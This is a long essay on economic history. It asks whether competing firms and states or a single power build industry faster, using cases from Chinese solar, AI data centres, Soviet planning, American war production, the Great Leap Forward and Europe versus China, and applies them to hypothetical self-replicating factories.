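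Dozens of companies were competing to cut costs, and each expected to survive by being larger than the others. But they also had cheap loans, land and electricity, often from local governments whose officials wanted factories in their own provinces. Worldwide demand was growing quickly as panels became cheaper. No comparable country built solar factories under a single owner, so it is hard to say how much of the speed came from competition.

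The International Energy Agency expected the world's solar factories to be able to make about 1,100 gigawatts of panels a year by the end of 2024, with more than 80 percent of that capacity in China. The world installed about 600 gigawatts that year, so nearly half of that capacity was surplus. Panel prices fell by more than half in two years, and growth in Chinese output slowed to less than 20 percent. Five of the largest manufacturers cut nearly a third of their workers in 2024.

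The companies tried to limit competition on their own. In October 2024 their association published a minimum price, but some members soon bid below it. More than 30 companies agreed to limit production that December. In July 2025 China's leaders began a wider campaign against what they call "involution," meaning competition so intense that everyone works harder and nobody gains. Officials summoned solar executives and pressed them to stop selling below cost and to close old plants. Prices for polysilicon, the raw material of most panels, rose sharply in the following months, but much of the surplus capacity remained. In January 2026 the competition regulator warned polysilicon makers not to fix output and prices among themselves. Critch had named antitrust law as an obstacle to this kind of restraint, and here it hindered a slowdown that the government wanted.

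A self-replicating system might not produce a surplus of this kind, because factories that use their own output to expand don't need outside buyers.

### AI data centres and their suppliers

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are now spending far more than the firms in the other cases. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up their capital spending, most of which goes to data centres and the chips inside them. In January the four companies together planned to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and by the end of October they had raised that to between $720 billion and $740 billion.

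| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

The firms spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter. That was 84 percent more than a year earlier, and equal to 84 percent of their total spending in 2024.

Their executives have said they fear falling behind. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he thought doing too little was the greater risk. Executives have to justify their budgets to shareholders, so these statements are weaker evidence than what the firms spend. Alphabet is now spending more than its business brings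 in. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026), its cash flow after investment was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, and it raised $28.7 billion by borrowing and $12.4 billion by selling shares.

The companies also have customers waiting. Alphabet's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, which would justify a lot of construction even without competition. So far there is little sign of idle data centres. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Waste is more likely to come from duplication, since several companies separately train similar AI models, but no public figures show how much of their equipment this uses.

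A surplus could still appear if demand falls short of expectations. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses would bring in. In the late 1840s, British railway companies were also borrowing and selling shares to finish their lines when investors lost confidence.

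All of these data centres depend on a few suppliers. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including nearly all leading AI processors. Its capital spending fell from $36 billion in 2022 to $30 billion in 2024, as the AI boom began. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, about 1.8 times its 2024 total. The four technology companies' spending will have grown about 2.9 times over the same two years, although part of that increase reflects higher chip prices.

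TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in January that he was nervous about whether demand for AI would last, and that investing carelessly would be a disaster for the company. TSMC has good reasons for caution. A chip plant takes two or three years to build, costs tens of billions of dollars and loses money quickly if it stands idle. TSMC also supplies nearly all the competitors in AI, so it profits whoever wins. Customers that can't get enough chips this year have almost no other supplier and will probably still want the chips next year. Waiting to expand would therefore mostly lengthen TSMC's queue of orders, whereas Meta or Alphabet could lose users to a rival if they waited.

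Memory chips are a less clear case. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90 percent of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. They expanded too much during the pandemic, lost billions of dollars when demand fell, and cut investment sharply in 2023, SK Hynix by more than half. When AI companies began buying memory in huge quantities, the three had too little factory space. Micron said in December 2025 that it could meet only half to two-thirds of the demand from several important customers, and prices rose steeply in the following months.

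When a market has only three sellers, each one keeps much of the benefit of a shortage, so limiting new capacity can be profitable. But the three memory makers had built too much capacity only a few years earlier, and their caution after 2023 may be due more to recent losses than to their small number. All three raised their investment plans once prices recovered. Construction time also limited them, because a memory plant can't be finished in six months no matter how much a firm spends.

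The data-centre figures cover four companies, which are expanding much faster than the three large memory makers, so the number of competitors explains little here. The consequences companies fear from waiting seem to matter more. Grenadier's model, in which a second firm removes most of the delay, fits the data-centre builders better than the memory makers.

A chip supplier as cautious as TSMC could also hold back self-replicating factories, however hard the robot makers raced each other.

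### Firms with a government above them

Competition sped up building most clearly when the alternative was a builder with a reason to go slowly. Bell kept telephones scarce because scarcity was profitable, and the French government delayed because it couldn't agree on a plan. A singleton that wanted factories for its own use would lack Bell's motive, and it would avoid France's problem if it could settle on a plan. Telephone growth was a little over twice as fast under competition, close to the most that rivals could gain over a prosperous planner in Binder's model. The match is partly coincidence, because Bell was a profit-seeking monopoly with a large backlog of demand.

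These companies also competed under governments that could overrule them. Parliament gave British railways the power to buy land from owners who didn't want to sell. American law ended Bell's patents on a fixed date, and courts and city officials later delayed independent companies in New York and Chicago. The cases are therefore better evidence for competition among builders, which a world government could also allow, than for a world of several equal powers.

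Rival powers might build more slowly because they have no government above them. Independent telephone companies could buy equipment, enforce contracts and string wires without soldiers to guard them, while the powers would have to pay for their own defence. When a railway company failed, another could buy its track and keep the trains running, but a war between powers could destroy their factories.

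Fear could also make countries build faster. Shareholders lose money when a company overbuilds or falls behind, but a country that falls behind may lose its independence. Its leaders could accept much larger losses than Alphabet's to avoid that, and its citizens, unlike Alphabet's shareholders, couldn't respond by selling shares.

Rival powers would also find it harder than companies do to stop building, because no government could step in if their agreement to limit factories broke down. American regulators eventually made rival telephone networks connect, which reduced the need to build everything twice. China's solar companies undercut their own minimum price within months, and their government then intervened.

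## Evidence from states and state-led industry

Governments have sometimes taken over decisions that competing companies normally make and directed whole economies toward machines, weapons or railways. These efforts are the closest historical evidence of what a single power could do if it decided to expand production.

### Feldman's model

In 1928 Grigory Feldman, an economist at the Soviet planning agency, published a model of how a planner could raise growth. It divides machines into those that make more machines and those that make consumer goods such as clothes. Machines can't move between the two groups, so the planner can change the mix only by deciding which group gets the new ones.

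Suppose an economy has 100 machines, of which 20 make machines. Each of those 20 builds a quarter of a machine a year, the same value that *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019), a set of teaching notes, uses. If nothing wears out, the economy gains five machines a year and grows at 5 percent. In general, if $K_p$ machines out of a total of $K$ make machines, and each builds $a$ a year, the total grows at the rate

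$$g = a\frac{K_p}{K}.$$

Faster growth therefore requires using a larger share of new machines to make more machines. If the planner assigns a fraction $\alpha$ of new machines to this work, the stock of machine-making machines grows at the rate $\alpha a$, and the growth rate of the whole economy gradually approaches the same value. The table compares a planner who assigns 20 percent with one who assigns 80 percent.

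| Years | Consumer-goods machines (20%) | Consumer-goods machines (80%) | Machine-making machines (20%) | Machine-making machines (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 103 | 89 | 26 | 54 |
| 10 | 132 | 112 | 33 | 148 |
| 15 | 169 | 175 | 42 | 402 |
| 20 | 217 | 348 | 54 | 1,092 |

Consumers are worse off under the second planner for more than 14 years and much better off after that. A planner who sent every new machine to the first group would approach growth of 0.25 a year, the maximum for this economy, but consumers would never get more than they had at the start.

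According to *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, a collection of writings by Soviet economists, Feldman also urged policymakers to raise output more quickly by getting more out of existing equipment until they could change its mix.

### Soviet industry, 1928–1940

The Soviet five-year plans followed Feldman's logic, though less drastically than the second planner in the table. Robert Allen, in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, puts $\alpha$ at 7 percent in the 1920s and 23 percent in the mid-1930s.

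Soviet industries that made equipment grew much faster than the rest of the economy. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) reports that between 1928 and 1940 the output of pig iron rose 4.5-fold, electricity ninefold and machine tools 20-fold. Machine tool output therefore doubled about every 2.8 years. GDP per person rose by 80 percent over the same period, or about 5 percent a year.

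Allen simulated the Soviet economy to find out which policies produced this growth. He started with a version in which investment followed its 1920s pattern and firms hired only workers who produced at least as much as they were paid. He then added the actual policies one at a time.

| Policies in the simulation | GDP in 1939 (1928 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Investment as in the 1920s, profit-minded hiring | 120 |
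| More investment in heavy industry | 144 |
| Firms also hire workers at a loss | 173 |
| The state also takes over farming | 181 |
| Actual result | 172 |

Heavy industry and extra hiring each raised Soviet GDP by about a fifth. Allen concludes that planning worked well and that the Soviet Union was among the most successful developing economies of the twentieth century. He also concludes that forcing peasants onto collective farms added very little to growth. The policy contributed to a famine that killed millions. Allen calls both collectivization and political repression catastrophes, and he doesn't think rapid growth required them.

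A robot economy would have no idle farm workers to employ, so the gain from hiring them would disappear, but the gain from investing in machines could be larger. Soviet growth slowed after the war partly because the country ran out of spare workers, a limit that robots would remove.

Cheremukhin and colleagues judge Soviet planning much less favorably. *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia through the Lens of a Neoclassical Growth Model* (2017) attributes Russia's slow industrialization before the First World War mainly to monopolies and barriers that kept new firms out. The Soviet state overcame these obstacles by moving workers and capital into industry, but productivity fell well below its earlier trend in both industry and farming.

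Sergei Guriev, one of the economists, explained the size of this loss in Broadstreet's *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?* At the start, farming employed 87 percent of workers but produced only 48 percent of GDP. If productivity in each sector had stayed the same, moving 20 of every 100 workers from farms to factories would have raised GDP by 69 percent. Because productivity fell, the Soviet economy ended up only slightly ahead of the Tsarist trend. Guriev and his colleagues estimate that, without its monopolies and entry barriers, Tsarist Russia would have had about 50 percent more GDP per person in 1940 than the Soviet Union did.

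The two sides disagree partly about whether the Tsarist trend would have continued. Allen attributes much of that trend to high wheat prices, which later collapsed, and he doubts that Russia would have reformed its institutions as Japan did. *Imperial Russia was doing fine without the Soviets* replies that foreign investors were already financing rapid industrial growth before 1914. But Allen and Guriev agree that markets for farm products could have continued alongside state investment in industry without slowing growth much. Guriev thinks this combination would have produced substantially more growth than Stalin's policies did.

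Private monopoly did worst, which is the useful result for Critch's comparison. A central planner could do somewhat better by ordering firms to expand, but a competitive market might have done better still if Russia could have created one. None of these came close to the growth Binder calculates for a fully automated economy.

### American war production

In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 aircraft. Ilzetzki notes in *Learning by Necessity* (2023) that two leading economists thought the country lacked the capacity to build them. American factories produced about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Between 1940 and 1943, output doubled about every nine months.

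Like China's solar industry, the aircraft industry could grow this fast because it took workers, metal and machine tools from the rest of the economy. Carmakers stopped making cars for civilians in February 1942, and Ford built bombers. Government purchases rose from 9 percent of GDP at the start of the war to 44 percent in 1945. The aircraft figures are therefore better evidence of how quickly a government can change what its factories make than of the maximum growth rate.

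Private companies ran most of the plants, but the army and navy bought nearly everything they made. Most contracts repaid a company's costs and added a fixed fee, so a company gained little by producing more cheaply than its rivals. Ilzetzki studied whether these plants became more productive when they received more orders. Officials gave more orders to plants they expected to deliver quickly, so comparing busy plants with quiet ones would have been misleading. He instead used changes in orders that came from changes in military strategy. When the air force wanted more bombers, for example, bomber plants got more orders whether or not they had become more efficient.

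He found that a 1 percent increase in demand raised the average plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. The effect over the following year was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that were operating near capacity. These plants replaced custom building with production lines, passed work to subcontractors and tried harder to reduce absences and quitting. Heavy orders from a single buyer can therefore push producers to improve, even when they have no reason to undercut each other. A singleton could place such orders too, although it might find it harder to motivate people who didn't believe they were fighting for survival.

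The government also got private yards to compete while it remained the only buyer. The US Maritime Commission ordered Liberty ships, simple cargo vessels built to one design, and eighteen yards delivered 2,708 of them in four years, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*. In 1942 a yard in Richmond, California, finished one in a record 29 days. A month later, a yard in Oregon finished one in 14 days, TIME's *Keel to Commission* reported. In November the Richmond yard launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel.

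Henry Kaiser's companies ran both yards, and his son Edgar managed the one in Oregon, so neither was trying to take the other's customers. The record build times also exaggerate how fast the yards worked, because crews had assembled large sections before the timing began. Admirals in Washington suspected a stunt. The Oregon yard's ordinary output is better evidence of its speed. It launched 11 ships from 11 building berths in September 1942.

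Since every yard built the same ship, the buyer could easily see which ones were slow. *Relative Efficiency of Shipyards Building Liberty Ships*, a wartime memo, compares yards that won contracts at about the same time. Among those that started in spring 1941, the faster group had done 90 to 100 percent of the work they had agreed to do, while the slower group had done 54 to 71 percent. Among yards with contracts from October, the range was 28 to 81 percent. The slowest of all, in South Portland, Maine, merged with a neighbouring yard in 1943. A single director could use the same kind of comparison to catch workshop managers who overstate how long a machine takes to build, provided that several workshops build the same machine and their managers don't coordinate their claims.

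Producing at this speed made the wider economy much less productive. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, calculates that manufacturing productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945, so the same labour and equipment produced almost a fifth less in 1945. Wartime measurements are uncertain because the government was the only buyer of bombers and controlled many prices. But productivity was still lower in 1948 than in 1941, and the country was at peace both times.

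Individual plants could improve while manufacturing as a whole became less productive, because the products kept changing. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), Field describes a factory that learns to build B-24 bombers cheaply and then switches to the larger B-29. Its costs jump at the switch and then fall again, so it almost always seems to be improving, even if it ends up no more productive. Much of what manufacturers learned also became useless when the country stopped making the weapons. A factory that made more factories of the same kind would keep using what it learned, so this part of the American experience probably understates how much such a system could improve.

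### Steel targets and false reports

China's leaders tried to transform industry even faster. They aimed to catch up with Britain's steel production in 15 years and America's in 20, according to Asia for Educators' *The Great Leap Forward and Its Failure* (2024). China had made about 5.4 million tonnes in 1957. *The Great Famine* gives the first target for 1958 as 6.2 million tonnes. The leaders raised it repeatedly, to 10.7 million by the end of August.

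During China's Great Leap Forward, millions of people built small furnaces and melted down pots, tools and scrap. MacroPolo's *Leaping Backward and Reforming Forward* (2018) describes the iron as too brittle for industrial use. But Wagner argues in *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel* (2011) that these backyard furnaces lasted only a few months and were not the main part of the iron and steel campaign. Small industrial plants using traditional or scaled-down modern furnaces made 4 million tonnes of pig iron in 1958. The government announced that it had met its steel target, but about 3 million of the 11 million tonnes it counted were nearly worthless.

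Steel output kept rising to about 18.7 million tonnes in 1960, then fell to 6.7 million in 1962. Central direction had more than tripled production in three years, but the country couldn't feed the workers or maintain the plants.

False reports made the disaster much worse. Chinese History for Teachers' *Great Leap Forward Overview* explains that local officials faced impossible grain targets and inflated their harvests, sometimes by hundreds of times. The state then demanded a share of the reported grain. For example, if a village harvested 100 tonnes and owed 30 percent, reporting 300 tonnes would oblige it to deliver 90, leaving it with 10 tonnes instead of 70. The encyclopedia article *Great Leap Forward* gives estimates of 15 to 55 million deaths in the famine that followed.

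Officials competed over reported output, so honest ones looked like failures beside neighbours who lied, and after 1959 the leadership punished critics as enemies of the revolution. A government can go on believing its officials' false reports until people starve, whereas a company in a market soon runs out of money if it invents sales. Inspectors of self-replicating factories would have to test whether the factories worked, since a count alone could include useless ones.

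### High-speed rail and promotion contests

Central planning worked far better for China's high-speed railways. The country opened its first 350-kilometre-an-hour line, between Beijing and Tianjin, in 2008. Its high-speed network had about 38,000 kilometres of track by the end of 2020 and passed 50,000 in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined. California's voters approved a high-speed line in 2008, but it had not begun passenger service by 2026.

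One railway authority planned China's routes and used standard designs for bridges, tunnels and track. The World Bank estimated in 2019 that China built its lines for about two-thirds of what other countries paid. The state could also take land quickly and borrow cheaply, and much of the money came from an emergency spending programme after the 2008 financial crisis. The state may have built too much, because many lines in the poorer west don't earn enough to cover their debts.

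The railway ministry relied on competition when it bought the original technology. In 2004 it invited foreign companies to offer their trains but controlled which Chinese manufacturers could negotiate with them. Siemens asked a high price and lost, then returned the next year with a much lower one. A singleton could arrange similar contests between its own divisions, but it could not draw on foreign companies that had already spent decades developing different trains.

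Officials in China's government also compete in a promotion contest, in which the central government promotes those whose provinces grow quickly. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, found that from 1979 to 1995, top provincial leaders with stronger economic performance were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs. If this contest explains part of China's growth, a single state can create some of the pressure that states face from rivals.

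Later evidence is mixed. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim found that growth between 1993 and 2009 helped provincial leaders win promotion more if they had worked with top politicians (*Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China*). The economist Michael Wiebe found no link between growth and promotion for leaders of prefectures, the level below provinces. *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, describes his failed attempts to replicate earlier findings.

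A contest can also reward reported results rather than real ones. *The Limits of Meritocracy* examined how well mayors enforced China's one-child policy. Mayors' self-reported results predicted who won promotion, but a measure they couldn't manipulate did not. The government seems to have wanted capable officials and underestimated how much mayors would lie.

Even honest contests can discourage cooperation, because contestants are rewarded only for their rank. A governor might reject a power line that would add one percentage point to growth at home and two points in the neighboring province. Competing companies can have the same problem, but a central government can order both provinces to build the line. It can also change what it rewards. China's leaders have told officials to pay more attention to pollution and debt, and a singleton could likewise stop rewarding growth at any time.

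### Rivals outside the country

All of these governments had rivals, so it is hard to know what they would have done without any. In February 1931 Stalin told a meeting of industrial managers that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten years or be crushed. Germany invaded a little more than ten years later. American factories were arming the country against Germany and Japan, and Mao set his steel targets by comparing China with Britain and America.

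Rivals also supplied much of the knowledge behind Soviet industrialization. Albert Kahn's Detroit architecture firm helped design hundreds of factories, and American engineers modeled the Magnitogorsk steelworks on one in Gary, Indiana. A country can expand quickly by copying foreign plants, without inventing much, but a singleton trying to build the first self-replicating factory would have nobody to copy.

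These drives show that a government can redirect an economy quickly, but not that it would choose to do so if it felt safe. The experience of the United States after 1945 suggests that it might not. The country had the only atomic bombs and about half of the world's manufacturing, and by 1948 it had cut government purchases to 16 percent of GDP. Factories went back to making cars and refrigerators, and families bought houses. The economy kept growing, but much more of the output went to consumers. The United States was still far from a singleton, however, and its military spending rose again once the Cold War intensified.

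High-speed rail is the example least connected to war. Chinese leaders wanted jobs, faster travel and prestige, and building the lines more slowly would not have exposed the country to conquest. A singleton could also want jobs and faster travel. This is some evidence that a powerful state will undertake huge construction projects without a threat, though an owner who wants good railways will eventually have enough of them.

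### Divided Europe and unified China

Single drives last only a few years, but Europe and China can be compared over a much longer period. After the fall of Rome, Europe remained divided among many states, while one empire governed most of China for much of that time. Europe industrialized first, and many historians think its political division helped.

The economic historian Philip Hoffman set out one version of this argument in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). In his model, two rulers compete for a prize worth $P$, such as territory or glory. Each must pay a fixed cost $b$ to raise an army and a tax system, and then chooses how much military effort $z$ to make. Each unit of effort costs ruler 1 $c_1$ and ruler 2 $c_2$, and a ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. If both fight, the total is

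$$z_1+z_2=\frac{P}{c_1+c_2},$$

and ruler 1 expects to gain

$$P\left(\frac{c_2}{c_1+c_2}\right)^2-b.$$

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 10 and effort costs each ruler 1 per unit. Together they exert 50 units of effort, and each expects to gain 15. If effort instead costs the second ruler 4 per unit, he expects to lose 6 by fighting, so he gives up. The first ruler takes the prize and has no reason to make further effort. Competition is strongest when rivals are similar, as with the evenly matched companies in Aghion and colleagues' study.

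Fighting also produces better weapons in Hoffman's model. Each unit of effort gives a ruler another chance to find an improvement, and rivals copy what works. In the model, progress lasts only if rulers fight often over valuable prizes, can raise money with little political difficulty, use a technology that still has room to improve, and can learn from their enemies. Hoffman argues that between about 1400 and 1800 only Europe met all four conditions for gunpowder weapons.

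His evidence fits the model reasonably well. Guns became much cheaper relative to other goods in England and France, and he estimates that French infantry became about 1.5 percent more effective per soldier each year between 1600 and 1750. China had invented gunpowder weapons, but its most dangerous enemies were often nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were less useful. Japan is a sharper test. In the sixteenth century, its warlords improved guns and fought with them on a large scale. After the Tokugawa family unified the country in the early seventeenth century, major wars and progress in firearms both nearly stopped. The sea protected Tokugawa Japan and it had little foreign contact, so it came closer than most states to having no serious rival. It began industrializing rapidly only after American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s.

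Hoffman's evidence is most directly about weapons and conquest. By his account, Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914. Better guns don't necessarily lead to better factories, and money that rulers spent on armies couldn't pay for roads or machines. His model therefore supports the claim that rivals will fortify and expand, as the DAOs do in Critch's story, more strongly than the claim that they will be the first to automate production.

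Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng, in *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), tried to explain why China and Europe had such different political systems. In their model, a government defends people against invaders, and an army protects nearby places better than distant ones. When a severe threat comes from one direction, as it did from the steppe north of China, a large empire can concentrate its army there and share the cost widely. When smaller threats come from several directions, as they did in Europe, one army can't be close to all of them, but several states can each defend their own area.

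The model predicts that an empire will place its capital near the dangerous frontier, which fits Beijing's location. It also predicts that the empire will tax its people less, because its provinces don't need armies against each other. The population then grows faster in peacetime. But if invaders break through or the government collapses, the damage spreads across the whole empire. The three economists found that China did have lower taxes, faster population growth in peacetime and more severe population losses than Europe.

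An empire that grows faster between disasters may not grow faster overall. Suppose its population grows by 1 percent a year but falls by a third once a century, while a divided region's population grows by 0.7 percent a year and falls by a tenth once a century. Both end the century about 80 percent larger. A singleton could similarly gain from not having to arm against neighbours, but it could lose more than rival states would if its one government failed. This argument is about the steadiness of growth and has little to do with selection for faster producers.

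In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel makes the stronger claim that modern economic growth required Europe's failure to rebuild an empire like Rome's. Rome had ruled most of Europe's population, and no later power ruled more than about a fifth for long. Competition between states, and between rulers, churches, cities and parliaments within them, gave new ideas and institutions many chances to survive. If one ruler suppressed an idea, people could often take it elsewhere.

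Voyages of exploration illustrate his argument. Portugal turned Columbus down, but he eventually found support in Spain. The Ming court stopped sending its great fleets into the Indian Ocean after 1433, and no other ruler in China could continue the voyages. A project has more chances of finding support when many governments decide independently, even without selection or fear. But one government's refusal isn't always permanent, and the Ming allowed private overseas trade again in 1567.

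The comparison is seriously limited because it covers only two regions, which differed in many ways besides the number of states. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), emphasizes Britain's conveniently located coal and its access to land and resources in the Americas. Allen has argued elsewhere that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so labour-saving machines paid for themselves there before they did in other countries. Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), agrees that political division helped, but stresses that scholars across Europe read and criticized each other's work. Rivals that kept their discoveries secret would lose that advantage.

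War also destroyed much of what competition might have helped to build. The Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth or more of Germany's population. Self-replicating factories could replace lost equipment faster than seventeenth-century towns could, but modern weapons could also destroy far more of it.

Many divided regions never industrialized on their own. Southeast Asia had many competing kingdoms, and Indian states fought each other with modern guns in the eighteenth century. Hoffman argues that India's rulers found it politically difficult to raise taxes. If he is right, having many rivals wasn't enough by itself. Even in Europe, more than a thousand years passed between the fall of Rome and the first useful steam engines. If division was necessary for industrialization, it worked too slowly for this history to show whether rivals would build a self-replicating factory ten years sooner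 than a single power.

Unified China also grew rapidly under the Song dynasty, founded in 960. The population roughly doubled to about 100 million, and people used paper money, printed books and water-powered machinery. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that iron production reached 125,000 tonnes in 1078, about nine times the level of 806. Other historians doubt the exact figure but agree that the industry was large. This growth happened inside one state with an enormous internal market, although private merchants and workshops did much of the production.

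The Song dynasty also had powerful enemies. It paid the neighbouring Liao empire to keep the peace, lost northern China to the Jin in 1127 and fell to the Mongols in 1279. Its government bought iron for weapons, so fear of its neighbours may have encouraged the iron industry's growth. The Qing dynasty was much more secure for most of the eighteenth century, when China's population roughly doubled but its industry changed far less than Britain's.
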